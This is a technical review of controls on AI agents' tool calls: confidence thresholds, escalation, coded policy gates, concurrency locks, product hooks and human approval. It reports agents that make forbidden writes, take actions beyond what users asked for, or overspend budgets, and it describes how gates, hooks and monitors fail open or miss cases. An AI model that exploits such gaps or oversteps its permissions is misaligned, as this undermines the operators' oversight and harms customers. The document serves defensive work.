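With a simpler gate that used only the ten sampled answers, even a unanimous vote can fall short of the threshold, as described earlier. In two of the six model setups, this gate never executed a clear instruction and triggered a question instead. Its loss on the smart-home set in those setups was 0.49 per instruction, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 for CATWAY with the same models. Nearly half of the instructions in that set were clear, and each needless question adds 1 to the loss, so these questions account for almost all of it.

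The study's design favours CATWAY in two ways. The three alternatives had no labelled examples to learn from. Derner also chose the final design from 120 versions using only calibration data, but he had drawn up the list of versions and the selection rule after seeing test results. The gate needs eleven model responses per decision, which is easier to justify for a refund than for an order lookup.

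### Passing doubtful decisions to a larger model or a person

In ReDAct, a small model hands a step to a larger one when the token probabilities of its proposed action are too low. On 400 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-80B alone succeeded 68.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 alone 78.3%. When Qwen3-80B handed about 15% of steps to GPT-5.2, the pair succeeded 80.8% of the time.

However, passing randomly chosen steps to GPT-5.2, with the same target number of calls, gave 77.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the larger model, regardless of which steps it handled. The extra 3.8 points from choosing the steps by confidence could be due to chance. Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold to produce a chosen number of calls to the larger model, so it controls spending but doesn't reflect how much damage each error would do.

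LoMASA also passes decisions to people. In tests on 1,512 simulated quoting decisions, the system settled 38.0% automatically. Fixed rules sent 42.5% to a manager, for example because the discount was too large. The system left less than half as many, 19.5%, to the salesperson because its confidence was too low.

LoMASA was right about whether to commit to a quote in 89.4% of the decisions it settled automatically, the same as a simple pricing rule. It made fewer commitments that later fell below the minimum profit margin, 15 compared with 26, but to achieve this it referred 53 of these decisions to the manager, 42 of them unnecessarily. Liu and Du also counted 49 risky cases that no fixed rule covered. The system sent 11 of them to the manager and 23 to the salesperson, and missed 15.

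LoMASA consulted a second, slower model before asking the salesperson, but that model settled only 1.5% of the decisions about whether to commit. The right answer depended on the next day's costs, which were not available to either model. In ReDAct, handing steps to the larger model helped because it was better at the task than the small one. The same difference is likely to apply to a shop's refunds. A stronger model may sort out a complicated order history, but the shop would still need to ask the customer which jacket was torn.

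### When a threshold is worth having

A threshold has to save more than it costs compared with two simple policies, reviewing every refund and reviewing none. Take the earlier costs of $200 for a wrong payment and $6 for a review, and suppose that 50 of 1,000 refunds are wrong and a review always finds the error. Suppose also that the scores are calibrated, and that the underlying scores for right and wrong refunds form two bell curves of equal width. With the best threshold for each score, the results would be:

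| Policy | Refunds reviewed | Wrong refunds paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review none | 0 | 50 | $10,000 |
| Review all | 1,000 | 0 | $6,000 |
| Score with AUROC 0.60 | 906 | 2 | about $5,900 |
| Score with AUROC 0.85 | 381 | 7 | about $3,700 |

A score as weak as the halfway scores on research questions would save about 1% compared with reviewing everything, which wouldn't cover the cost of maintaining it. A score as good as the end-of-task ones would save 39%. The saving also depends on the error rate. If only five of the 1,000 refunds were wrong, reviewing none would cost $1,000, and even a perfect score could save at most $970.

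A shop can test whether an agent's confidence score is useful before using a threshold to block refunds. It can record a score for every proposed refund, have people check a random sample, and see whether the score predicts mistakes better than simple measures such as the number of steps taken or the refund amount. If it doesn't, the shop should use the simpler measure.

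## Experiments with business rules enforced in code

Code can check some business rules without a confidence score. If a shop accepts refund requests for 90 days, the code only needs to compare two dates. Several research groups have tested what happens when code enforces more of a company's written rules. Most used τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. An agent passes a task mainly by leaving the database in the right state.

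### How a sentence becomes a test

Under the benchmark's airline policy, an agent can't cancel a booking once the customer has flown any part of it. Otherwise, the agent can cancel if at least one of four things is true:

- The customer booked in the last 24 hours.
- The airline cancelled the flight.
- The booking is in business class.
- The customer has travel insurance that covers their reason for cancelling.

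The cancellation tool doesn't check any of this, and cancels whichever booking the agent names. A gate can apply the policy first, as a test on the tool name, the arguments and the current records:

block if tool = cancel_reservation and (*flown* or not (*recent* or *airline cancelled* or *business* or *insured reason*))

The gate uses the booking number in the call to find the record. Suppose the record shows an economy ticket, bought three days ago without insurance, for a flight next week that the airline hasn't cancelled. None of the four conditions holds, so the gate blocks the cancellation. A customer who insists that they booked this morning can't change the result, because the gate takes the booking time from the record.

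The insurance condition is harder to code because the customer's reason appears in the conversation, not in the booking. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) checked agents' work with 16 hand-written airline rules that left out the reason. The rules therefore accepted cancellations for reasons the insurance didn't cover.

### When a fact is missing

NOMOS is a program that translates a written policy into rules of two types. A forbidden rule blocks a call while some condition is true, and a precondition blocks a call until some condition is true. The difference matters when the gate has no information:

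| Rule | Condition true | Condition false | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: no flight changes if the ticket is basic economy | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Precondition: no booking until the customer has confirmed | Allow | Block | Block |

If the agent tries to change a flight before it has read the booking, a rule that forbids changes to basic economy tickets lets the change through, because the ticket type is not yet known. A precondition is safer because it blocks the call until the required information is available, so preconditions are the preferred rule type in NOMOS for confirmations and authorisations.

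NOMOS turned the cancellation policy into a forbidden rule, which blocks the call when none of the four conditions holds. Its ten airline rules didn't include a precondition that the agent has read the booking, but an engineer can add one. In a test with Llama-3.3-70B, only two violations got past the gate, both of the reference rule about looking up a booking first.

### Four gates for an airline

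In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested hand-written gates on the same airline tasks. In 78% of the failures they observed with the cheap model gpt-4o-mini, no tool call returned an error but the database was wrong, so neither the agent nor its operator had any sign of the failure.

Their four gates checked cancellations, checked baggage changes, blocked changes to the number of passengers, and blocked writes to records the agent hadn't read. A blocked call returned a reason, so the agent could try something else. The gates failed open, so a call ran if its gate crashed. The table gives the share of runs that passed:

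| Model | Runs per condition | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The repeat makes the gpt-4o-mini result fairly reliable for these 50 tasks. The gpt-5.2 result is weaker because Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat it, and the 95% interval for its gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. But the gates blocked at least one call in 43 of the 250 gpt-5.2 runs, which suggests a much stronger model still proposes forbidden writes. Both models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

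Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked at least one call. On those tasks, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it passed in all five runs from 8% to 26%.

To find out how often each gate was right, Reddy and colleagues compared the blocked calls with the correct solution to each task. They included a fifth gate that they had left out of the main test:

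| Gate | Calls blocked | Rightly blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic economy (not in the main test) | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, even though it was just as deterministic as the cancellation gate. The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. Even the passenger gate, which was right every time, didn't help the agent finish more tasks. After a gate stops a wrong call, the agent may not find a right one. On one task, the agent kept running into the same block and failed all five runs.

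The gates added little where the tools already enforced the rules. In the benchmark's retail tasks, the order tools return an error if the agent tries something forbidden. Success fell from 40 to 37 of 64 runs when retail gates were added. The difference could be chance, though a bug in the gates had blocked some corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. On a separate set of 200 function-calling tasks without silent violations, a simple gate never blocked anything. A shop should check which calls its tools already reject before it writes gates for them.

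The study may overstate the gates' benefit. Reddy and colleagues chose the four gates using gpt-4o-mini's results on these tasks, then repeated the experiment with new random seeds on the same tasks. They also didn't test whether a stronger reminder of the rules in the prompt would have worked as well. A reminder probably wouldn't help in the task where a customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation, because the agent there is wrong about the facts, not the rule. With the gates, two models passed that task in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 without them.

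### Translating a whole policy

Writing each gate by hand is slow, so Yu and colleagues had a small open model, gemma-4-26B, turn the policy documents into rules. The model read each policy five times and proposed 79 airline rules and 53 retail rules, many of them duplicates. Ordinary code then found structural faults in 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. After repairs, merging and a majority vote, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained.

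The retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have started. In the airline rules, the model required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only look things up. In a separate test with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked. A larger commercial model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

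Structural checks can't detect a rule that runs but has the wrong meaning. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model instead produced a rule that blocked payment requests when the bill was overdue, the only time the policy allows them. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule over past conversations. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

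They then ran the agent with the finished rules and counted violations with separate hand-written rules:

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Writes carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Runs that passed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither change in the last row is statistically clear, although the airline agent became more consistent across repeated runs. Over half of the 40 violations left in retail were of two rules that the model never extracted from the policy. Yu and colleagues work for the company that built NOMOS and haven't released its code, but they published every rule it enforced.

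The airline figures depend heavily on the interpretation of one policy sentence, which tells the agent to list the details of a change and get a "yes" before making it. NOMOS treats each "yes" as approval for one attempt at one write. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent listed together, the violation rate without a gate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%. The confirmation rule also accounted for 61% of the gate's airline blocks.

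In one conversation, the customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's first attempt to make it failed because of a formatting error. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it apologised for a "system restriction" and transferred the customer to a human.

Yu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that an agent retrying on its own may depart from what the customer approved. That danger is real, but tying the confirmation to the exact details of the call would also prevent it. The agent could then repeat an identical call after a definite failure, but a change in price or date would need new confirmation. If the control layer resends a timed-out refund with the same idempotency key, it is still making the payment the customer approved, so it shouldn't need to ask again.

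### Rules that records can't settle

JevAct, the gate in *Think Before You Act*, uses a separate model for questions that code can't answer from a database, such as whether a customer asked for a cancellation or only asked what one would cost. For cancellations, it combines eight yes-or-no answers, including whether the customer requested the cancellation, whether they confirmed it, and whether at least one of the policy's grounds applies. The call passes only if all eight count as "yes". An answer counts as "no" only when the probability of "yes" is 5% or less, so a 20% probability that the customer confirmed still counts as "yes".

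This threshold produces few false blocks but misses most wrong calls. On 260 labelled airline writes, the model's answers flagged 32 of the 101 wrong calls and 2 of the 159 right ones. A stricter threshold couldn't have caught all the rest, because 42 of the wrong calls broke none of the rules in the coded questions. The questions covered the airline's policy but not everything the customer wanted, just as a refund for the wrong jacket can satisfy all of a shop's rules.

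The researchers also tested the parts of JevAct separately, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one run of each airline task:

| Version | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50% |
| Model's answers only | 57.1% |
| Code checks only | 68% |
| Both | 72% |
| Every write sent back once, with no real check | 50% |

Most of the benefit came from code. The model added four points, or two tasks out of 50. The last row suggests that GPT-4.1 needed a real check, not just another try. But with gpt-oss-120b as the agent, sending back every write helped as much as the full gate, so some reported gains from gates may come from making the agent try again.

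Results across more models were mixed. On telecom tasks, where JevAct also checks whether the agent is giving up too early, all eight models improved. The share of tasks Claude Opus 5.5 passed in all three runs rose from 74.6% to 82.5%. On airline tasks, four of six models improved by this measure and two got worse. The telecom gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

There is good evidence for using code to check dates and amounts. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 writes that their hand-coded rules had already classified. The model and the rules disagreed on 77, and in 30 of those the records showed the model was wrong. In four cases, for example, it classified a booking made 23 hours earlier as outside the 24-hour window. The rules were wrong in three of the 77. Most of the other disagreements depended on how to interpret the confirmation rule,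 which more computation can't settle.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) limits the model to sorting facts about a call into fixed categories, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted document. Fixed rules then decide whether the call may run. Before deployment, a program called a solver searches every combination of categories for one that would break a stated safety requirement. An administrator also reviews the rules. The solver can show that the rules meet the stated requirements, but not that the model will categorize a particular email address correctly.

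The researchers tested ActGov against instructions hidden in emails and web pages. On AgentDyn, a set of long tasks with many tools, it cut the success rate of attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 8.6% to 0.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. On the simpler AgentDojo tasks, ActGov stopped every attack on all four models tested, but DeepSeek's completion rate fell from 87.8% to 75.5%.

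An earlier system, described by Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, also uses a model to supply the facts and code to make the decision. The systems divide the work as follows:

| System | Model's job before deployment | Model's job for each call |
|---|---|---|
| Airline gates | None | None |
| NOMOS | Extract rules from the policy | None |
| JevAct | Write the questions and the code | Answer questions about the conversation |
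| ActGov | Propose rules | Sort facts into categories |
| VeriGuard | Write the rules as code | Fill in the facts the code needs |

For a refund agent, the airline gates and NOMOS suit rules about dates, amounts and order status, because the shop can test the code in advance. A rule about the customer's reason for wanting a refund needs a model or a person to judge it. If the agent records the reason in a form and code reads the form, the decision still depends on the agent's judgment, even though the gate looks deterministic.

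### Limits shared between calls

A rule such as "no refund above $100" depends only on the call itself. A cap of $100 per customer per day also depends on other calls, which may be running at the same moment. Suppose two agents each propose a $60 refund to the same customer, on different orders:

| Step | Each call checked separately | Amount reserved first |
|---|---|---|
| Check the first refund | $0 spent, so $60 fits | $60 fits; reserve it, leaving $40 |
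| Check the second refund | $0 spent, so $60 fits | $60 doesn't fit in $40; stop the call |
| Pay | $120 | $60 |

Both separate checks were correct when the gate ran them. A guard that detects changes to each order wouldn't help either, because neither refund changes the other order.

One solution is to check and write in a single database transaction. The database locks the customer's total, checks that $60 fits, adds it, records the refund and releases the lock. The second call can't read the total until the first has finished, so it finds only $40 left. This works for store credit that the shop keeps in its own database.

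A card refund goes through an outside payments company. If the shop kept its database transaction open until the company replied, every other refund under the same cap would have to wait, and cancelling the transaction wouldn't bring the money back. The shop can instead reserve the $60 in a short transaction before it sends the payment. If the payment succeeds, the shop records the $60 as spent. If it definitely fails, the shop releases the $60, and if the request times out, the money stays reserved.

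*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) presents MasuGate, a system that supports both methods. In one test, 256 simultaneous transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. Without coordination, about 80 went through, and adding an existing policy engine made no difference because the engine had only the total it was given. Both MasuGate methods allowed exactly 50.

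A single lock on the whole system also allowed exactly 50, but it makes unrelated calls wait for each other. MasuGate locks only the budget that a call uses. When each transfer needed 10 milliseconds of work and there were 16 separate budgets, MasuGate handled 86 transfers a second and the single lock handled 53.

Reservations matter most when a person has to approve the call. Peng and Wu tested transfers that waited one second for approval while others competed for the same budget. When MasuGate only rechecked the budget at the end, every waiting transfer lost its place to competing transfers and failed after approval. With reservations, all the waiting transfers went through.

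In a simulated purchasing test with shared budgets and stock, two existing governance tools let through an average of 13 and 41 purchases that were no longer within the limits when they were made. MasuGate let through none. The purchases were made by a script rather than a language model, which is reasonable for testing the locks but doesn't show how often real agents would make conflicting purchases.

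Reserving money for a pending refund can block another valid refund. If a $60 refund waits overnight for a manager who then refuses it, the shop will have turned away a $50 refund that was within the cap. The gate should therefore block a refund if the money has already been paid out, but return "retry later" if another call has only reserved it.

MasuGate's guarantee also fails if anyone can spend from the budget by another route, such as a separate refund screen for support workers. For outside services, Peng and Wu recommend reserving first, then sending the request with an idempotency key and quarantining unclear results. They haven't yet built or tested that version.

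### Who keeps the rules up to date

When a shop changes its refund window from 90 days to 60, someone also has to change the code that enforces it. Peng and Wu tried to make this easier by separating the rules, which a policy team can read and edit, from the trusted code that looks up budgets and moves money. Five typical policy changes took 18 lines of edits to the rules and 4 to the trusted code, compared with 22 lines of edits to the trusted code when the rules were written directly into it. Line counts are a crude measure, but with the rules separated, a policy team could have changed a daily limit to a weekly one without touching any code that moves money.

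The policy's owner also has to resolve ambiguities in the text, which VeriGuard lists before it writes the final rule. If nobody is available, VeriGuard picks the most plausible reading. That is risky for a question like whether one "yes" approves two changes, because the company may not learn which reading VeriGuard chose until a customer complains.

Rules also don't transfer easily to new settings. With rules developed for AgentDojo, ActGov completed only 10.0% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks, compared with 60.0% with rules developed for AgentDyn. The 60.0% may overstate performance on new tasks, because Zhang and colleagues divided the attacks between development and testing in a way that probably left the same ordinary tasks in both. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), its system for checking contracts against one company's guidelines would need new rules and a new expert review for another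 company.

NOMOS shows that a rule suited to one job can block most of the legitimate work in another. Its banking rules allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or paid before. This stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but ordinary task completion fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. A similar rule for a workplace chat agent cut completion from 90.5% to 14.3%, because much of that agent's legitimate work involved links and channels it found by reading messages.

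A coded rule also needs tests from someone who didn't write it. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends independently written scenarios and mutation tests, in which an engineer deliberately breaks a rule to see whether the tests catch it. Independent checks can still miss mistakes, though. NOMOS wrongly blocked some basic-economy customers from upgrading their cabin, which the airline's policy allows. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used to check NOMOS contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules couldn't reveal it.

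Past conversations are a good source of further tests. JevAct ran its airline code over logged calls and had a model review the violations the code reported. On tasks set aside for testing, one round of repairs cut the share of correct writes flagged as violations from 11.3% to 1.4%. A shop could do the same each time its policy changes, with a person checking a sample of the calls that the new version would block. This would probably have exposed the fault in the airline's baggage gate before it stopped any customers.

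## Deployed products and operating guidance

Many agent products let engineers add checks through a hook, a point where the product pauses to run the engineer's own program. A hook that runs before a tool call can be used to allow or block that call.

### Hooks that can stop a call

In March 2026, Uchibeke listed production hooks of this kind in OpenClaw, Cursor, Claude Code, LangChain and CrewAI, and a beta hook for n8n. Uchibeke's own control layer, Open Agent Passport, connects to these hooks. Its checks took a median of 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, excluding network time, and 174 milliseconds on a local machine, which is less time than most tool calls take.

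Uchibeke describes the restrictive policy that stopped all 879 attacks as permitting no actions and setting a $0 limit, so it would also stop every genuine refund.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, a Claude Code hook can deny a tool call or have the program ask the user. If the hook returns no decision, the normal permission rules apply. But a failed hook doesn't always stop the call. If a hook depends on an MCP server that isn't connected, Claude Code records an error and carries on. Anthropic recommends permission rules rather than hooks for hard limits, because the filter that selects commands for a hook is approximate.

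Cursor's *Hooks* describes a hook that runs before any tool and can allow the call, deny it or change its arguments. Cursor accepts "ask" as a response from the hook but doesn't act on it, so the hook can't escalate a call to a person. If the hook crashes or times out, the call proceeds unless the engineer has set the hook to fail closed. That setting helps only if Cursor tries to run the hook. An August 2026 bug report, *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, describes a Windows version of Cursor's command-line program that ran none of the user's hooks, including those set to fail closed.

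### Ready-made rules from GitLab and Microsoft

GitLab, a software development platform, lets administrators set rules for agent tools without programming. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an administrator can set each tool to "always allow", "always ask" or "always deny", and the rule that applies depends on the user's role. By default, read-only tools run without approval, but tools that write or delete need the user's approval. A project can make its group's rules stricter but not looser. If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools.

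These rules apply to a whole tool regardless of the arguments, so a shop with a similar scheme would treat a $5 refund and a $5,000 refund the same way.

The rules also did not apply everywhere agents could run. The July 2026 version of GitLab's *Agent tool governance* warns that they have no effect on agents running on the servers that build and test code. In August, GitLab's *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied to Duo Agent Platform* reported that the rules also had no effect in the command-line program or the newer chat in code editors. In the reported example, users still saw approval prompts for a tool that the administrator had allowed, which is only a nuisance. But the same fault could in principle let a user's program pre-approve a tool that the administrator had set to "ask".

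GitLab wrote a fix but left it off by default, according to GitLab's *[FF] duo_workflow_local_tool_governance*. An earlier version of that notice mentions a known case in which an error during rule lookup lets calls through. Operators can therefore learn from documentation what a product lets them configure, but not whether the rule works on their own system. To find out, they have to propose a call that the rule should stop.

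In April 2026, Microsoft described its Agent Governance Toolkit, a control layer in public preview that sits between an MCP client and its tool servers. It checks each call against written rules, then allows it, denies it or requires approval. It also scans tool descriptions and replies for hidden instructions. MCP itself has no such checkpoint and no circuit breaker.

Microsoft tested a model with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. With only safety instructions in its prompt, the model had a policy violation rate of 26.67%. Microsoft's post doesn't give the rate with the toolkit in place, so the test supports having a gate but doesn't show whether the toolkit reduces violations. The toolkit judges each call separately, so it can miss a harmful sequence of individually allowed calls.

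A companion package, Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, adds circuit breakers, error budgets and cost limits. Each breaker covers one agent instead of one dependency, so if the payments service failed, the breaker could stop a refund agent from doing work that doesn't involve payments. Its error budgets set the share of failures a team will tolerate, so they don't limit retries. The cost limit restricts retries only loosely. In the package's examples, an order lookup costs 2 cents and a model decision costs 15 cents, so an agent with a $2 limit per task could repeat the pair 11 times.

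### Which of the five conditions come built in

The table shows what each product's documentation describes. "Custom code" means that an engineer could add the check.

| Product | Dependency health | Data freshness | Retry budget | Confidence | Business rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Agent Passport | Custom code | Custom code | Built-in limit on calls per minute; custom code for retries | Custom code | Built in |
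| Claude Code | Custom code | Custom code | Custom code | Built-in yes-or-no check by a model; custom code for a probability | Built in for tools and commands; custom code for refund amounts |
| Cursor | Custom code | Custom code | Custom code | Custom code | Custom code |
| GitLab | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Built in, by role and tool |
| Microsoft's toolkit and Agent SRE | Built in for each agent; custom code for each dependency | Custom code | Built-in cost limits; custom code for retries | Custom code | Built in |

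None of these products has a built-in freshness check, a built-in circuit breaker for each dependency, a true retry budget or a calibrated probability that a call is right. Business rules are probably more common because a product can check a tool's name or a payment's size from the call itself, while checking freshness requires the shop's own records. Open Agent Passport's rules can't look anything up, so other code would have to fetch the order's current version and add it to the call.

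Cursor's documentation shows what the custom code for health and retries might look like, although a shop would build it into whatever program runs its refund agent:

1. When a payments call fails, one hook records the failure in a store that all the agents share. Cursor labels each failure as a timeout, an error or a denied permission, so the hook can ignore calls that a gate refused.
2. Before the next payments call, a second hook reads the record. If there are too many recent failures, it denies the call and tells the agent when to try again.
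3. The second hook also adds an idempotency key to every refund, and reuses the original key if an earlier attempt timed out.

Freshness is harder to handle with a hook, because the data can change after the hook finishes and before the tool writes. The same gap made separate checks fail in ShiftGuard's forced races. The hook can reread the order, but a conditional write has to be part of the tool.

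The documented decisions are mostly versions of allow, ask and deny. None is a quarantine, so a shop would have to build its own process for refunds that time out.

### AWS's guidance on failing dependencies

In the 2026 guidance for agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS), *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends a circuit breaker for every external dependency, with the breaker's state kept in a fast store that every agent can read. The example breaker has an error threshold of 50% within 60 seconds and a timeout threshold of five consecutive timeouts, and it tests for recovery every 30 seconds. AWS says the right values depend on the dependency.

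The 50% rule needs a minimum number of calls, which the example leaves out. Fifty agents that each call the payments service once every ten minutes make about five calls a minute in total. If 10% of calls normally fail, at least three of the five will fail in about 0.9% of minutes, so the breaker would open on a healthy service about 12 times a day. The timeout rule, which requires five timeouts in a row, would open it only about once every two weeks, even if all the normal failures were timeouts. In a complete outage, the timeout rule would still trip in about a minute.

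AWS also recommends a separate fallback plan for each capability. When a tool fails, the agent tries an equivalent tool, then offers a reduced service, then hands the task to a person. When a model is unavailable, the system switches to another. The system should tell users when quality has dropped.

Both kinds of switch can undermine other gates. If a refund times out and the agent retries it through a second payments company, that company won't recognise the first one's idempotency key, and the customer may get $360. A confidence threshold set for the old model may not suit the new one. AWS's example falls back from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the weaker Claude 3 Haiku. Until the shop has tested the fallback model, it should send more of that model's refunds to people for approval.

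### AWS's guidance on approvals

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* bases the level of approval on risk. Reads run without approval, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, such as several reviewers. Fixed rules set the level. A model can suggest one, but coded rules must recheck the suggestion because text an attacker has planted in the request could make the model rate the request as low-risk.

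Claude Code's auto mode uses a model for many of these decisions and handles planted text differently. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. The model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees, and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's history.

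For refund amounts and dates, AWS's approach has better support, since coded checks did most of the work in the airline experiments.

AWS's baseline requires strict approval for payments, even a $5 refund, but AWS also warns that reviewing everything leads to rubber-stamping. To avoid this, it suggests standing approvals limited to a specific command, pattern of arguments or resource. Riskier operations either don't qualify or need regular reconfirmation. For example, a shop might approve refunds under $20 to the original card for a month at a time.

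AWS says the safe default is usually to block a call if no reviewer answers in time. For refunds, continuing to hold the call and finding another reviewer would often be better, because blocking a proper refund costs the shop $40 under the earlier estimates. AWS publishes no measurements with either set of advice, so its recommendations rest on engineering judgment.

### How people respond to permission prompts

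Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and it put the figure at 97% in August. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they checked more closely when a request was to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These answers are self-reported and probably overstate how careful people are.

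In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an assistant through a scripted day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

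Another group first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had set 81% of their rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added participants to this group after the initial randomisation, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Still, it suggests that letting people write their own rules doesn't help much if the rules mostly produce more questions.

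### What a high approval rate means

An approval rate of 97% doesn't establish whether reviewers are careful. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposed calls are bad. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 calls at random also approves 97% but catches only about one bad call. The rate also depends on the mix of requests. In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action approved about 73% of their prompts, partly because 39% of the actions were unrequested.

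Someone has to plant calls that are known to be bad to separate careful reviewers from careless ones. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the share that people caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to plant the command, so differences between testers may account for some of it.

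People can be more critical of other kinds of request. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though a rejection may only mean that they prefer another approach. The information in the prompt may also matter. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, while *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in deployed products show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. A refund reviewer should therefore see the customer's request, the order and any earlier attempts alongside the proposed call.

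### How often to ask a person

The value of an escalation depends on how many bad calls the reviewer catches. Take the earlier costs of $200 for a wrong refund, $6 for a review and $40 for blocking a proper refund, and suppose that the reviewer never refuses a proper one. If the reviewer catches a share *q* of wrong refunds, a review costs $6 plus the losses from the wrong refunds it misses:

6 + 200(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

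where *p* is the probability that the refund is right. Comparing this with the cost of proceeding, 200(1 − *p*), and of blocking, 40*p*, gives these thresholds:

| Wrong refunds the reviewer catches | Block below | Escalate between | Proceed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.15 and 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.72 and 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.81 and 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 18% or less | 0.83 | Never | 0.83 |

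If a reviewer were as attentive as Yan's participants, a shop would benefit from asking them about only a fairly narrow band of refunds. A reviewer who caught wrong refunds at the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers would never be worth paying $6. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for a shop, because a support worker who can call the customer may do much better than a tester approving commands in someone else's code.

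Reviewers can also catch a smaller share of errors as the number of escalations rises. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that the safest escalation rate is therefore below 100%. As a made-up example, suppose 50 of 1,000 refunds are wrong. If a gate escalates the 100 most doubtful refunds, including 40 of the wrong ones, and a fresh reviewer catches 80% of those 40, the review stops 32 wrong refunds. If the gate escalates all 1,000 and a tired reviewer catches 20% of the wrong ones, the review stops only ten. The conclusion depends on how quickly real reviewers tire.

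Narrow standing approvals can reduce approval prompts while still limiting what an agent can do. *Options, Not Clicks* describes ConLeash, a system that lets users approve a kind of action within a stated boundary, such as a particular resource. ConLeash automatically allowed 41.9% of tool calls because they fell within a boundary the user had already approved.

A shop can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding a few incorrect refunds to the review queue, with software that blocks their payment. If reviewers catch fewer of these after a long run of approvals, the shop can shorten their shifts or escalate fewer refunds.

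## Incident reports

Engineers and customers have published accounts of agents that overspent budgets or deleted live data. These accounts are good evidence that such failures happen outside tests, and readers can work out from the more detailed ones which check was missing.

### Sixty-three overspent budgets

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents ran up unexpected bills for model use. Khan searched the public bug trackers of 21 agent projects for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", found 167 candidates and kept 110. The other 47 include feature requests and maintainers' admissions that a budget control was missing or broken.

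A second person labelled the entries independently. The two largely agreed on which entries were real failures but only moderately on their causes, so these counts, which cover all 110 entries, are approximate:

| Main cause | Entries |
|---|---|
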